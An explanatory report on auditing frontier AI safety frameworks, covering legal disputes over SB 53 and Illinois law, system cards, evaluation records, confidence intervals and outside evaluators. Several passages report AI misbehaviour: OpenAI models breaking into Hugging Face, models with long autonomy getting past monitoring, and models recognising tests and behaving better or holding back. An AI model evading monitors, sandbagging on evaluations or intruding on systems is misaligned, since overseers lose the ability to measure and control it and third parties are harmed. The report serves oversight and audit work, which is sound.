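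For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

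OpenAI based its defense on the existing wording, which it called "ambiguous" in the system card. It wrote there that it had intended the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

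The framework gives some support to both readings. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get past its monitoring. OpenAI's reading fits this reason for the rule, but Calvin's is more natural because the rule as written is broader.

OpenAI's claim about the model was also hard to check. The company admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, although a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. Other parts of the card cast doubt on the claim. OpenAI described the model's performance in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen it make progress over tens of hours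 of analysis. OpenAI had never defined a threshold for long-range autonomy, so these observations do not prove that the model crossed one.

If the safeguards did apply, the system card suggests that OpenAI had not met the requirement. The company had monitored its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would be inadequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

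There is no known ruling on the allegation. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state has since acted against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on* (2026) announced a subpoena in September, in an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, another AI company. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

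A register could have exposed the problem months earlier. The person filling in the row would have had to ask how many internal users make a deployment "large-scale", whether autonomy mattered, and which test would decide it. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rules before releasing the model. To check this, an auditor would look for a record of the interpretation dated before the release.

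#### The same problem at the "Critical" level

The Hugging Face incident started a similar argument about OpenAI's highest danger level, Critical. The company had committed to halting further development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and building working exploits "of all severity levels" for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the models had crossed the threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, on a plain reading, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute.

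OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability. In response, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on whether "might" is enough to trigger it, and on whether the new security rules count as the safeguards OpenAI had to specify. OpenAI had earlier treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. A register should record whether the same rule applies to every threshold, and who decides.

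### Versions and changes

*Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and publish and justify any material changes within 30 days. Even when a review leads to no changes, the developer needs to keep a dated record of who took part and what they considered, so that the auditor can verify that the review took place.

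The Act does not define "material". A practical test is whether the edit would change any entry in the register other than the version date. Narrowing a safeguard to fewer models would be material, but correcting a typing error would not. This test raises a problem for OpenAI's clarification in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. If the clarification narrowed the duty, it belonged in a revised framework with a justification, since California has the same 30-day rule. If it only explained the duty, the original wording had to support that explanation. OpenAI promised clearer wording in February but in August still described revising the framework as future work.

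Frameworks can change faster than companies can test a model. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, and the policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The Illinois Act does not specify which version governs a model that a company tests under one version and releases under the next.

The safest rule is that the version of the framework in force on the day of release governs the release, while the record of each earlier step names the version in force at the time. Suppose a company finishes testing a model under version 3 on 20 February and plans to release it on 10 March. Version 4, which adds a cyber test, takes effect on 1 March. The company should run that test before the release, unless version 4 contains a published exception for models already in testing.

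A company could also meet the 30-day deadline for publishing a change and still be held to its old rule. Suppose it weakens a rule on 1 June, releases a model under the weaker rule on 10 June and publishes the change on 30 June. On 10 June the public could see only the stricter rule, so an auditor could reasonably hold the company to it. The company can avoid this dispute by publishing the change before relying on it.

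Some developers now maintain two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. These developers have to check one document whenever they change the other, and the register needs an extra field to show which document contains each promise.

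### One source for every published fact

The same test result may appear in a system card, a filing with a state agency, a report to the EU's AI Office, a blog post and a share prospectus. Different teams write these documents for different readers and on different dates. At OpenAI, one subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI publishes system cards at launch, but decides every six months whether to update the EU reports on its most capable models. It updates a report sooner if it has reason to think its risk assessment no longer holds. Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Documents that agreed at launch can therefore conflict months later, even if no one has made a false statement.

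A developer can prevent most conflicts between its documents by keeping one approved file of facts. Each entry contains the exact statement, the model version, the test conditions, a link to the evidence, the approver's name, the date, and a list of the documents that use it. Staff copy from the file, not from one another's documents. If a number turns out to be wrong, the entry's owner keeps the old entry, adds the new number with a date and a reason, and corrects each document on the list. A system card describes a model at a particular time, so it should carry a dated correction. If the developer replaces the number without a note, readers who saved the old copy will find two cards with the same title and different results.

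The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains a small conflict of this kind. In one test, several models attempted 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI writes that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved the scenario called "Leaked Token", but the table on the same page shows that model failing it and GPT-5.2-Codex passing. The totals agree with the table, so the error is probably in the text. It is harmless, but it shows how easily two accounts of one result can differ, even within one document.

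A number can also mislead when it is quoted without its conditions. The card gives GPT-5.2-Thinking a pass rate of 47 percent, or 7 of 15 scenarios, but the table has no result for that model in 4 of them. Its pass rate on the other 11 is 64 percent. Either figure is defensible in a table that shows the gaps. A blog post that quoted only "47 percent" would make the newer model's 80 percent look like a larger improvement than the evidence supports.

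#### Redacted and full versions

Illinois lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The auditor can see the full versions and compare them with the published ones.

Companies can keep the full and public copies of a document consistent by editing only the full one. Staff mark the passages to remove, software produces the public copy, and both copies carry the same version number. Someone then has to read the public copy on its own, because a redaction can make a true sentence misleading. Suppose a full report states that a filter stopped 98 percent of dangerous requests in English and 71 percent in other languages. If the company removes the second figure for security reasons, readers will assume that the filter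 works equally well in every language. The company should instead remove both figures or describe the weakness in general terms.

A public summary of a confidential report needs the same check. OpenAI says the account of cyber safeguards in its GPT-5.3-Codex card summarizes an internal report that contained details useful to attackers. An auditor could read both and see whether the summary is fair.

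#### Machine-readable summaries

In its transparency report, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the Act does not name one. Like the rest of the transparency report, the summaries are due from 1 January 2027, a year before the audits.

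A useful file would have separate fields for the model version, the test, its date, the result, the danger threshold and the framework version. Researchers could then write a program to compare two releases and find any tests the company had dropped, which is slow to do by reading long system cards. The format does not ensure that the numbers are correct. The file is also another copy that can disagree with the others, so developers should generate both it and the system card from the approved file of facts.

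### Missing and late system cards

A missing card is a more serious failure than a conflicting one. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Fortune, 2025). No American frontier law then required one. When the company, now operating as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), California's SB 53 was in force. Forkast, a trade publication, found no model card or system card with the release. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

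There are two differently worded Grok 4.5 cards from SpaceXAI. The law requires the report before or at release, so the date each card appeared matters. The company describes the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, but a large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. To settle the questions of timing and content, an auditor would need dated copies of both versions and someone who could explain the differences.

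OpenAI regularly publishes system cards but has faced a complaint that some contents were missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that the company had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. A developer would catch such an omission by giving each promised assessment a row in a register and checking every row the day before release.

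### Liability for false statements

Illinois bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Breaking a framework and misdescribing compliance with it are separate violations, so a company that finishes a required test two days after release and then writes in the system card that it completed all tests beforehand could face two penalties.

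The approved file of facts is also valuable in court because of the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. A dated entry with evidence attached and an approver's name helps show that the company had grounds for a number it published, even if that number later proved wrong. California's lawmakers added a similar exemption to SB 53 and, according to a California Assembly analysis, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

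Developers also face legal risk outside the frontier laws. The Illinois Act leaves duties under other laws in place. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's November suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims. A share prospectus carries more risk than a system card. Under the federal Securities Act of 1933, investors can hold a company liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it made the statement in good faith. A safety claim that is defensible in a system card may therefore need more evidence before it goes into a prospectus, which matters now that SpaceXAI has sold shares to the public.

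### What reviewers found in published frameworks

Most large developers have a safety framework to audit, but reviewers have found wide gaps in these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. In its original 2024 review, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. This shared structure helps auditors, but it does not make the thresholds measurable.

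Reviews of individual frameworks are more critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the 2025 rewrite fixed a confused approach to misuse, but called for commitments to report security incidents and a statement of which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded the safety practices of frontier developers and gave none higher than a C+.

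Those reviews mainly judge whether a company's plans are good enough, but xAI apparently failed to follow its own. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported from company documents that xAI violated the policy it had published in August 2025 when it released its model Grok Code Fast 1 soon afterward. Outsiders caught the violation because the policy was specific enough for them to tell that xAI hadn't followed it.

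### Whether binding frameworks make promises vaguer

OpenAI's two frameworks give some support to the objection that penalties encourage companies to keep their promises vague. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to halting development of a model at the Critical level. In its legal framework, it defines the top cyber tier almost identically but doesn't commit to halting development, only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. However, OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, so a court might consider both.

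The laws cannot explain all the vagueness. OpenAI wrote the disputed rule on "large-scale internal deployment" in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Companies also loosen promises because they have found them unworkable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company would not follow. It also warned that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

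A company still has good reasons to be precise. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that every framework must address, so a company cannot leave out the difficult ones. It can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Johnston made this point in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute when he said SB 53 sets a low floor, under which a company chooses its own plan, describes it honestly and changes it as needed. Vague wording also did not protect OpenAI from a public accusation, although it did give the company a defense.

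These replies show that companies can be precise without undue burden, but companies may still choose not to be. Even if the published framework stays vague, a register gives staff exact rules and gives the auditor something to test when she assesses internal controls. The public would still see only the vague version. Regulators could fix this by setting a minimum level of detail for published frameworks, which would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by promising less than its competitors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

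## Records of model evaluations and safety tests

A developer that publishes a test score should be able to show how it got the number. An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the test, or to argue that the company drew the wrong conclusion from it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The company's own records have to contain these details, and staff have to save them during the test, because a year later nobody can reliably reconstruct a prompt or a deleted checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training).

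### One evaluation from plan to published number

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model could help attackers break into computer systems. It has 200 security tasks, and software can mark each one as solved or unsolved. Under its framework, the company must add safeguards if the model solves at least half of them. The system card later reports a score of 46 percent. The table lists the records the company needs to save during this process.

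| Item | What staff save | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | The ability and threat in question; the score that triggers action; the date of the decision | To check that staff did not choose the threshold after seeing the score |
| Checkpoint | Exact identifiers of the tested and released versions; which safeguards were on | To tell whether the result applies to the model that customers use |
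| Test version | Every task as the model received it; how staff chose any subset; changes from the designer's version | To compare the score with those of other models or human experts |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions; available software; limits on time and computing | To run the test again under the same conditions |
| Elicitation | Every method staff tried to draw out the model's full ability, including those that did not help | To judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
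| Attempts | The number per task and the rule for combining them | To know what "46 percent" means |
| Raw transcripts | Everything the model received, wrote and did, including runs that crashed | To grade the answers again and find faults in the test |
| Grading | The marking software or rubric; who or what graded; how often graders agreed | To detect lenient or unreliable grading |
| Exclusions | Each task or run left out, with the reason and date | To recalculate the score with those results restored |
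| Uncertainty | The result of every attempt at every task; the interval and how staff calculated it | To see how far chance could have moved the score |
| Review | Reviewers' names, comments and dates; unresolved disagreements | To check whether anyone outside the test team challenged the result |

The date when the threshold was set matters because people who have already seen a score of 46 percent can easily persuade themselves that 50 percent was always the right line. The plan should also explain what each outcome would mean, since a test can be good at ruling out an ability but poor at proving it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example entry for a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills. In that example, a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would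 be only minor evidence that it has such ability, and would call for more testing.

Excluding tasks can decide the result. If the developer discards 16 of the failed tasks as faulty, 92 successes out of 184 make exactly 50 percent, and it must apply the safeguards. If it discards 16 solved tasks instead, the score falls to 41 percent. Either decision could be honest, because tasks often turn out to be faulty. The nonprofit METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its main set of test tasks. It generally did so because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. Staff should record whether they had already seen the results when they excluded a task, and calculate the score with and without the excluded tasks.

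People find many of these faults by reading transcripts. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, because it refuses, or because a tool crashes. Refusals and crashes are not evidence that the model cannot do the task, since an attacker may find a way around the refusal and have tools that work.

Open-ended answers need a human or an AI model to grade them. For human graders, the record should include their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how they settled disagreements. For an AI grader, it should include the exact model, its instructions, and a comparison of its grades with those of human experts on a sample of answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognized answers from their own model family and scored them more favorably.

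Test software can save much of the evaluation record automatically. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, logs the settings, messages and task scores for each run. METR has moved its own tests to Inspect. A widely used log format means auditors don't have to learn a different one at each company. But staff still have to record discussions from meetings themselves, such as why they chose a particular checkpoint to test or who objected to a threshold.

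### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for the public version of such a record. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers tests with fixed sets of questions or tasks on chemical and biological abilities, although they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

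- relevance to a threat, including the meaning of different scores and an example question;
- how people built and graded the test;
- elicitation, including the exact model version and the safeguards in place;
- performance, including uncertainty and the number of runs;
- a comparison with human experts or another baseline;
- interpretation, including what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

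A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the test designer's original paper. A company may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

STREAM's criteria cover only how an evaluation is reported, so a report on a badly designed evaluation could still meet them all. An auditor can use STREAM to find missing information but still has to judge the quality of the evaluation itself.

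*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025. For most of the evaluations, two analysts worked independently and then settled their differences in a group. The companies received the judgments and could object. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any single test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

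The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. There are 23 criteria if alternatives, such as human and AI grading, are counted as one. Each of 16 was partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing elicitation and stating the conditions that would have changed the conclusion.

These scores need some care because Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, the three reports predate it, and three is a small sample. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports at the time were probably worse. They also had the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

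Other proposals from 2025 cover matters that STREAM treats briefly or leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues list "Audit Cards", which describe the resources behind an evaluation and any independent review of it, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which includes rules for disclosing a test's limitations. A developer that saves everything in the table above can fill in any of these forms later.

### What a score of 46 percent proves

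The hypothetical model solved 92 of 200 tasks, so its score p is 0.46 and the number of tasks n is 200. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the company drew another 200 tasks of the same kind:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.46 × 0.54/200) ≈ 0.035.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 39 percent to 53 percent. Because the interval includes the 50 percent threshold, the record does not show that the model is below it. The whole interval would have been below 50 percent if the model had solved 86 tasks or fewer, or had scored 46 percent on a test of about 600 tasks.

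Whether the company kept its promise depends on the wording of the framework. If it must act when the model "scores at least 50 percent on the test", a score of 46 percent requires no action. But if it must act when the model "can solve half of such tasks", that score doesn't show that the company may skip the safeguards. The company should settle this in its plan before the test. A cautious company could promise to act whenever the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. Under that rule, however, a model with a true success rate of 45 percent would still trigger the safeguards about two times in three.

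The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks come from 20 computer systems with ten tasks each, a model that cannot get into one system may fail all ten tasks on that system, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. When METR calculates its intervals, it allows for this by resampling whole families of related tasks, as well as single tasks and runs. An auditor can do the same only if the record shows which family each task belongs to.

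### Two honest reports that disagree

The number of attempts can change a score more than any error in grading. Suppose the hypothetical model always solves 60 of the 200 tasks, never solves another 60, and solves each of the remaining 80 on 40 percent of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it solves 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 tasks on average, which is the 46 percent in the system card. If an outside evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected number rises to 60 + 80 × (1 − 0.6^5), or about 134 tasks, which is 67 percent.

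Both reports are correct. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who gets caught after a single failure. The developer should choose the number of attempts when it writes the plan, based on the threat it has in mind.

A company could instead make many attempts at each task and average the results. The expected score would still be 46 percent, but the estimate would be more precise. In this example, even unlimited attempts would narrow the 95 percent interval only to about 41 to 51 percent, because the 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the company could have used. Adding tasks would narrow the interval more than adding attempts.

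A later checkpoint can cause the same kind of disagreement. The developer tested its model on 3 March and then trained it for two more weeks before release. The evaluator tests the released version, with one attempt per task, and it solves 104 tasks, or 52 percent. The two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. To find out whether the model really improved, an analyst compares the two versions task by task:

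- If the later version solved 30 tasks that the earlier one failed, and failed 18 that the earlier one solved, the net gain is 12 tasks with a standard error of √(30 + 18), or about 7. Chance could explain it.
- If those numbers are 16 and 4, the net gain is again 12, but the standard error is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation.

The totals are identical in both cases, so a company that saved only the totals could not answer the question. For full credit under STREAM, a company that tested only an earlier version of its model must estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the released one. Whatever the analyst concludes, the developer now has a score above the threshold for the version it released, and must account for that result in its risk assessment.

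### Comparing models as tests wear out

A test saturates when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Reed and colleagues give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, which may have been the ceiling for that format. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. If a company had set a threshold of 50 percent, o3 would have been above it in the first format and below it in the second. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

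Giving every model the same tasks, tools, time limit and number of attempts is the simplest way to keep scores comparable. But a newer model may need different tools to show its full ability. A developer can run the test with fixed settings to compare models, and run it again to judge risk, using the best settings it can find. It should label which score is which, because staff could otherwise quote whichever one suits them.

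When a test does have to change, a developer can do an overlap run, testing some of the same models on both the old and new versions to see how much of the difference in results comes from the new test. METR did this for its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. No single conversion factor could have corrected for shifts in opposite directions, so an overlap run needs several models, both weak and strong.

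METR had also changed its test software, so it compared the old and new software on the same tasks. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. METR could establish that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs only because it had separated the change in software from the change in tasks.

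METR could not retest some older models because they were no longer publicly available. A developer can avoid this problem with its own models by keeping the old checkpoints and the software that runs them. It should also keep a log of changes to each test, with the date, the old and new settings, the reason, the approver and the overlap results. If the test becomes harder, the developer should record whether and how the threshold changed, because 50 percent on the new test does not represent the same ability as 50 percent on the old one.

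#### Faster models and harder measurements

In January 2026, METR already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete. METR then added much longer tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. The measured pace depends partly on the test. In January, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 using its old tasks, and every 131 days using its new ones. Progress was fast by either measure, but a change like the 55 percent rise for GPT-5 could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

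The longest tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a note from March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the time horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) instead accounted for failed human attempts, which METR had left out, and the time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's time horizon.

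Outsiders can reanalyze METR's results because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code with *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. A developer that keeps its raw results, including failed human attempts, can answer such questions from an auditor.

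METR's November update also included open-ended tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A company can compare such verdicts over time only if it saves the definition of the bar, the judges' names and the work they judged. It can also check whether the judges have become stricter by mixing some of last year's work, unlabeled, into this year's batch.

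### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that leading models adapt to the person they believe they are talking to. In the experiment, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers changed the identity they presented to the model but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but when the model believed it was talking to AI laboratory employees, it gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer models no longer do.

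A company therefore cannot treat the absence of such remarks as proof that the model was unaware. Its record should include:

- the identity, account type and setting that staff presented to the model;
- how they searched the transcripts for signs of awareness, and whether they could read the model's reasoning;
- every passage they found, and what may have given the test away, such as an invented company name;
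- the score with and without the affected runs;
- the results of any repeat with a more realistic setting.

The hypothetical security test shows why both scores matter. Staff find signs in 30 of the 200 transcripts that the model recognized it was being tested. It solved 6 of those 30 tasks and 86 of the other 170, so excluding the 30 runs raises its score from 46 to 51 percent. The model may have held back when it recognized a test, or the 30 tasks may have been harder, and their difficulty may have made them look artificial. Staff can investigate by rewriting the 30 tasks to look more realistic, without making them easier, and running them again. If they only delete the 30 runs or ignore the signs, they can't tell which explanation is right.

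Experts disagree about what else would help. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of ordinary use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. A developer could use such samples to check its tests rather than replace them, provided it records how it chose the samples.

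### Red-team exercises and safeguard tests

In a red-team exercise, people try to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. A report that nobody succeeded means little without a record of how hard they tried. Three generalists with an afternoon and a standard account test a model much less thoroughly than a specialist team with a month and a description of the safeguards. Staff should save the testers' skills, hours, goals and type of access, along with the versions of the model and the safeguards. They should also save the failed attempts so that an auditor can see which approaches nobody tried.

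The confidence interval from the security test does not work for red-team results. If testers get through twice in 400 attempts, the success rate is 0.5 percent, but an attacker who finds one of those two methods will use it every time. The record should treat each success as a separate finding, with its severity, the fix and the results of retesting the same method and close variations. The working details of an attack belong in a restricted file, with only a general description in the main record.

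Tests of a particular safeguard, such as a filter, produce numbers that are easier to compare. Staff have to measure both how many dangerous requests the filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every dangerous request. A hypothetical filter stops 490 of 500 dangerous test requests and wrongly blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. Customers complain, so engineers relax the settings, and the number of wrongly blocked requests falls to 5. If nobody runs the dangerous requests again, the company will go on publishing a 98 percent success rate for settings it no longer uses. A record that ties each result to a version of the settings would show that the new settings were never tested on dangerous requests.

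McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The version without them represents what an attacker could do after getting past them. The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher on dangerous tasks, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also damages its abilities. The record should therefore explain how staff removed the safeguards, because a reader may otherwise take a low score caused by this damage as evidence that the original model lacks dangerous abilities.

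### Outside evaluators' reports

An outside evaluator's findings depend heavily on the terms of its work. METR stated these terms at the top of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, published in November 2026 (METR, 2026). METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It used the model through its API, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

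METR concluded that the model was substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, so the conclusion is less independent than the word "external" might suggest. The most useful document for an auditor would be METR's first draft with Anthropic's edits marked, which the public cannot see. Factual corrections are normal, but if an edit weakened a conclusion, the record should show who asked for it and why METR agreed.

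Dates and version names matter here too. METR's observations dated from 23 September, 47 days before it published them. In the meantime it had completed a broader assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to much more internal information. It referred readers to that assessment, in which it calls the tested version "Model 3 Early". A developer's records therefore need a list that matches such names to checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. A finding about an early version, for example, could lapse when the company resumes training.

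Redactions limit what the public can learn from outside reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A developer should keep a similar table for every outside report, together with the unredacted text, so that an auditor can check whether each redaction matches the stated reason.

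METR's *Progress Report* (2025) names AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Under those three headings, a developer could record who paid, what the contract prohibited, which model versions and safeguards the evaluator could use, when access began and ended, and who controlled publication. The time allowed should have its own entry, because an evaluator who found nothing in five days has shown less than one who found nothing in five weeks. Readers will assume the longer period if the report gives no dates.

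Companies do not have to accept everything an evaluator recommends, but they should record their answer to each finding, with a reason, a name and a date. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator advises the developer to repeat the security test with five attempts per task. The head of testing declines because the release is four days away. If she writes that down, the people who approve the release will know that the company rejected the advice for lack of time.

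## Records of risk assessments and release decisions

A company cannot decide whether to release a model from a test score alone. The hypothetical developer with the security test has scores above and below its threshold, and its managers still have to judge what an attacker could do with the model, how much of that the safeguards would stop, and whether the company can accept the remaining risk.

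The release decision follows from the judgment made in the risk assessment. An auditor needs a record of both, because an Illinois framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or, in the words of the Illinois General Assembly, "use it extensively internally".

### The decision file

A decision file holds everything an outsider needs to follow the reasoning from the test results to the signed release decision. The Act does not prescribe such a file. The table shows what the hypothetical developer's file might contain for a release planned for 31 March, and the date the decision-makers received each piece of evidence.

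| Part | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A criminal group tells the model to shut down a hospital network. The model carries out the attack unsupervised, and more than 50 patients die. |
| Evidence for the risk | The release version solved 52 percent of the security tasks (27 March). The evaluator warned that more attempts would raise the score (27 March). |
| Evidence against | The early checkpoint solved 46 percent (3 March). The test networks had no defenders watching them, as real hospitals often do (known since January). |
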